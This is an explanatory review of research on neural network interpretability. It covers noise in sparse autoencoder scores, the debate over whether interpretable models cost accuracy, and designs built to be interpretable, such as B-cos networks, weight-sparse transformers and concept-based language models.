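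Random noise in a score pulls a measured correlation towards zero. For Pearson's coefficient, the effect is approximately:

measured r = true r × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If individual features' detection scores had a true correlation of 0.5 with some perfectly measured quantity, a reliability of 0.18 would reduce the measured correlation to about 0.21. A study of individual features could therefore easily miss a real relationship.

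Averages over many features are much steadier, because random errors partly cancel. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The average was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. But similar autoencoders also have similar averages. When Chanin compared four versions of one design, each trained three times, the explanation score did not reliably distinguish them. Van der Ben and colleagues likewise found that choices in the procedure accounted for more of the variance in scores than the autoencoder's design did.

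Wang and colleagues' averages are probably noisier than Chanin's. Each comes from 1,400 judgements (14 for each of 100 features), which gives a standard error of at least about 0.01 if 84% of the judgements are correct. If the autoencoders' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.02, the reliability is 0.8, and a true Pearson correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.45. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it would be measured as 0.35. Noise in the steering scores would lower the measured correlation further. Noise reduces Kendall's τ in a similar way, so the true τ between interpretability and steering may be somewhat higher than the measured 0.298.

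Choices that stay the same throughout a study, such as the explainer or the collection of texts, can bias a correlation in either direction by favouring some autoencoders or language models over others. This bias is not random noise, so averaging over more features does not remove it. Researchers would have to repeat the whole comparison with a different explainer and different texts to see whether the result holds.

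## Networks trained to be interpretable and what it costs in accuracy

Researchers trained most of the networks described so far only to perform well, and scored their interpretability afterwards. Others train networks to be interpretable from the start, then measure how much performance they lose or how much extra compute they need. Reported results range from no loss to a more than hundredfold increase in compute, but few of these experiments compare networks with equal size, data and compute.

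### The dispute over a trade-off

*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) says that many practitioners are reluctant to give up the accuracy of black-box models, whose workings people cannot follow, and prefer to explain them afterwards. However, the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that complex models are not necessarily more accurate, and that the trade-off between interpretability and performance appears when better performance requires more complexity.

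Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare call for models that are interpretable by design. Rudin gives examples of interpretable models with state-of-the-art accuracy, and of cases where choosing an interpretable model improved performance. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) discusses Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. It predicts that few black boxes, if any, would pass.

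The argument for this position is that many different models may fit a dataset about equally well. Suppose a bank wants to predict missed payments, and salary, rent and postcode all carry much the same information. A model could use any one of them, or a complicated mixture, and make nearly the same number of errors. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is interpretable. But an interpretable one may not exist, and if it does, someone still has to find it.

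Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. They didn't test any black-box models, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable methods. They cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but that comparison focused on one family of interpretable models.

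The benchmark does show what simplicity costs among interpretable methods. When the task was to predict a number, the best methods were explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each variable, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Both clearly beat linear regression. When the task was to choose between two classes, most methods performed about equally well. Billa and colleagues also compared the complexity of closely related methods:

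| Change of method | Predictive performance | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression to LASSO, which sets many coefficients to zero | no significant difference | fewer terms |
| Linear regression to LASSO with polynomial terms | better | many more terms |
| Ordinary decision trees to optimal sparse trees | slightly worse | fewer branching points |

The simpler models lost little or no accuracy in two of the three cases, but the optimal sparse trees took about 100 times longer to train than ordinary trees. Rudin's position therefore looks reasonable for tabular data, although an equally broad benchmark that included black boxes would test it better.

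### Interpretability as a restriction on learning

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy explain in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* why restricting a learner to interpretable models can help or hurt. They split test error into two parts:

test error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best model the learner is allowed to choose. The estimation error is how much worse its actual choice is because its training data are limited. Ruling out some models can never lower the approximation error, but it can lower the estimation error by leaving fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data.

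Suppose a model has to predict a yes-or-no outcome from ten yes-or-no facts, and all 1,024 combinations of facts are equally common. The outcome matches the first fact in 90% of combinations, and the exceptions are scattered. An interpretable learner is allowed to use only one fact. An unrestricted learner keeps a lookup table with an entry for each combination in its training data, and guesses on the rest.

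| Training examples (invented case) | Test error, one fact | Test error, lookup table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 45% |
| 1,650 | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | below 0.01% |

The one-fact rule has an approximation error of 10% and almost no estimation error. The lookup table has no approximation error, but its estimation error is large until the training data include most of the combinations. Restricting the model to a one-fact rule therefore lowers test error when data are scarce and raises it when they are plentiful.

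Symbolic regression showed a similar pattern in the benchmark, doing exceptionally well on small datasets but less well on larger ones, where its formulas stayed very short. Billa and colleagues ruled out a lack of training time as the main cause and suspect that the method penalises complexity too heavily.

The theory shows that both effects are possible in neural networks, but not which will be larger. It bounds the estimation error by the worst case over all allowed models, and a trained network may do much better. It also assumes that whether a model counts as interpretable doesn't depend on the training examples.

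Another assumption is that the learner can find the model that best fits its data, which can fail for interpretable models. One example is rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. No efficient algorithm can find such a rule from examples, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. An equivalent rule in a different form is easy to learn, but it may have to combine thousands of small conditions, even when each example has only ten yes-or-no facts. The readable rule is just as accurate but may take too long to find.

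### A bound based on local explanations

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, link generalisation to how well simple functions imitate a network near each input. For every input x′, a local explanation is a simple function g_x′, usually linear, that imitates the network f in the neighbourhood of x′. The misfit at an input x is the average of (f(x) − g_x′(x))² over nearby points x′. With high probability:

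test error ≤ 4 · training error + 2 · misfit on new data + 4 · misfit on training data + O(B · ρ · R · ln m)

Both errors are mean squared errors, and m is the number of training examples. R measures how well the simple functions can fit random labels, and usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods of the training examples overlap, and ranges from 1 if they are all identical to √m if none overlap.

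The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the test data. It also assumes that the outputs lie between −B and B, and that the neighbourhoods and the type of simple function are fixed in advance.

If simple functions can approximate a network across wide neighbourhoods, both the misfit and ρ can be small, which guarantees good generalisation. A more erratic network needs narrow neighbourhoods, which raise ρ. With 10,000 examples, R is roughly 0.01, ignoring constants. The product of R and ρ is then 0.01 if the neighbourhoods overlap completely, but 1 if they don't overlap at all, which is too large to be useful. On several small regression datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood sizes for which ρ grew only as about m^0.2, where m is the number of examples, without the misfit rising sharply. For 10,000 examples, that would make the product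 about 0.06.

Nagarajan and Li (2021) write in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, a plain-language article on the theorem, that a large bound suggests bad generalisation. This doesn't follow, because the theorem gives only an upper limit, and a network's actual error may be far below it. For images, neighbourhoods of practical size hardly overlap, so the bound is uninformative for most of the networks in earlier sections. A linear explanation with thousands of terms could also satisfy the theorem yet be unreadable. The experiments measured ρ and how well explanations fit new data, but did not test whether networks with simpler explanations had lower test error.

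### Searching for introspectable designs

Some experiments covered earlier changed a network's training objective, for instance to penalise class selectivity or reward readable gradients. Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, changed the network's design instead. Their program searched 15,625 possible designs by repeatedly combining and altering the most successful ones. One version rewarded only accuracy, and another also rewarded introspectability.

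Introspectability is computed by averaging the activations of every unit in the network over the images of each class, which gives one list per class. The score is the average cosine distance between the lists for each pair of classes. If two classes activate entirely different units, their distance is 1. If one class activates two units equally and the other activates only the first, their distance is 0.29.

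| Dataset and search | Highest accuracy | Median accuracy | Highest introspectability | Median introspectability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy only | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| Small ImageNet images, accuracy only | 47.8% | 44.9% | 0.301 | 0.053 |
| Small ImageNet images, both | 47.3% | 39.1% | 0.317 | 0.104 |

Searching for both accuracy and introspectability hardly changed the highest accuracy but lowered the median by 6 to 10 points. That drop exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because the search is designed to keep a range of networks, including introspectable ones with poor accuracy. The table also doesn't show whether any one network achieved both the highest accuracy and the highest introspectability.

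On each dataset, both searches used the same images and ran for the same number of generations. The networks did not all have the same size or need the same compute, because each connection could be a convolution, a simple average or nothing. Introspectability is also close to class selectivity, and a network can separate classes well even when people can't tell how it does so.

### B-cos networks

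B-cos networks change the calculation inside each unit. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the results. A B-cos unit also reduces its output when the pattern of the inputs doesn't match the pattern of the weights:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1) · (w · x) / ‖w‖

With B = 1, the first factor disappears, so for an input of length 1, cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 give outputs of 0.9 and 0.3. With B = 2, the outputs are 0.81 and 0.09, so a unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. For any single image, the whole network is exactly equivalent to one weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights in that sum provide a heatmap that is faithful by design.

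In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted ordinary image classifiers into B-cos networks by raising B from 1 to 2, removing the constants that units add to their outputs, and training the networks further. The converted networks did about as well as B-cos networks trained from scratch on interpretability metrics such as heatmap localisation, and were often more accurate than both those networks and the ordinary ones. A converted DenseNet-121 reached the accuracy of its from-scratch counterpart 4.7 times faster, and a small vision transformer did so 9 times faster.

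These comparisons used the same basic designs and ImageNet data, but different amounts of training. A converted network has had its original training as well as the further training, and the speed-ups count only the further training. Some of the gain over ordinary networks could therefore come from the extra training, as in Shen and colleagues' attempt to raise IIS. It is fairer to compare ordinary and B-cos networks that were both trained from scratch, and Arya and colleagues describe their accuracies as similar. B-cos networks therefore seem to offer better heatmaps with little or no loss of accuracy. But a heatmap shows which pixels mattered, and people may still not understand what the units between input and output detect.

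### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a language model's internal steps readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

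They measured interpretability on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, a program removed as many nodes (neurons and other individual channels) as it could while keeping the loss on the task at a fixed level. It removed a node by holding it at its average value. The remaining nodes and connections form the task's circuit, and a circuit with fewer connections counts as more interpretable.

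The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit helped the researchers predict an error. To decide how many brackets to close, one sparse model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute this signal, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary, or dense, models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the readable circuit helped predict how the models would generalise but didn't make the sparse model generalise better.

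At the same loss on their training task of predicting code, sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than dense ones. Gao and colleagues also varied the sparse models' size and training:

| Change | Loss on predicting code | Circuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number | worse | smaller |
| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | better | smaller |
| More training text | better | generally larger |

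Performance and interpretability would therefore rise together in a study that varied only width, but trade off against each other in one that varied only sparsity or the amount of training.

The 16-fold difference probably overstates the gain in readability. The program removes nodes but not individual connections, so a dense circuit keeps every connection between its remaining nodes, including useless ones. Ten nodes feeding into ten others would add 100 connections to the count. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for readability, and they worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), supports their result with a different measure, finding that a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be interpreted one by one, far more than in dense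 models.

The comparison matches sparse models with dense models of similar performance, but the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run. With equal compute, they would perform much worse. This is partly because current chips process large blocks of numbers efficiently but not scattered ones. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it. They also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

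### Language models with built-in concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report a much smaller cost. Just before a model's output, they insert a module that rewrites its representation as a sum of contributions from known concepts, plus a remainder. The model scores each possible token with a weighted sum of the representation's entries, so the score splits into the same parts:

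score of a token = contributions of known concepts + contribution of the remainder

If "legal language" contributes 2.0, "dates" 0.5 and the remainder 1.5, the token scores 4.0, and known concepts account for 62.5% of that score. To train the module, Madsen and colleagues built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts.

They trained two kinds of language model, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in hidden tokens, each with and without the module. They compared the models at equal compute over a thousandfold range, trying different combinations of model size and amount of data at each level. Models with the module performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with compute. This is the most closely matched of the comparisons with ordinary networks, though the concept labels give the interpretable models extra information, and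 producing the labels also takes compute.

If the cost is a fixed amount of loss, compensating for it still becomes more expensive as models grow, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute. Suppose the part of the loss that compute can remove starts at 1.0 and shrinks in proportion to compute to the power −0.05. Making up for a fixed cost of 0.05 would at first take 2.8 times the compute. With a budget 1,000 times larger, it would take 4.3 times. (These figures are invented.)

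Madsen and colleagues also trained a larger model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion weights. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. The gap could come from less training compute or from differences in data and design, so it doesn't measure how interpretability affects accuracy.

The models' interpretability scores improved with compute. Larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately, and known concepts accounted for more of their output. But the models were trained to predict these labels, and larger models usually do better at what they are trained to do. A concept's score may also carry information unrelated to the concept's name, as in the concept-based image classifiers. The rising scores therefore don't establish that people would understand the larger models better.
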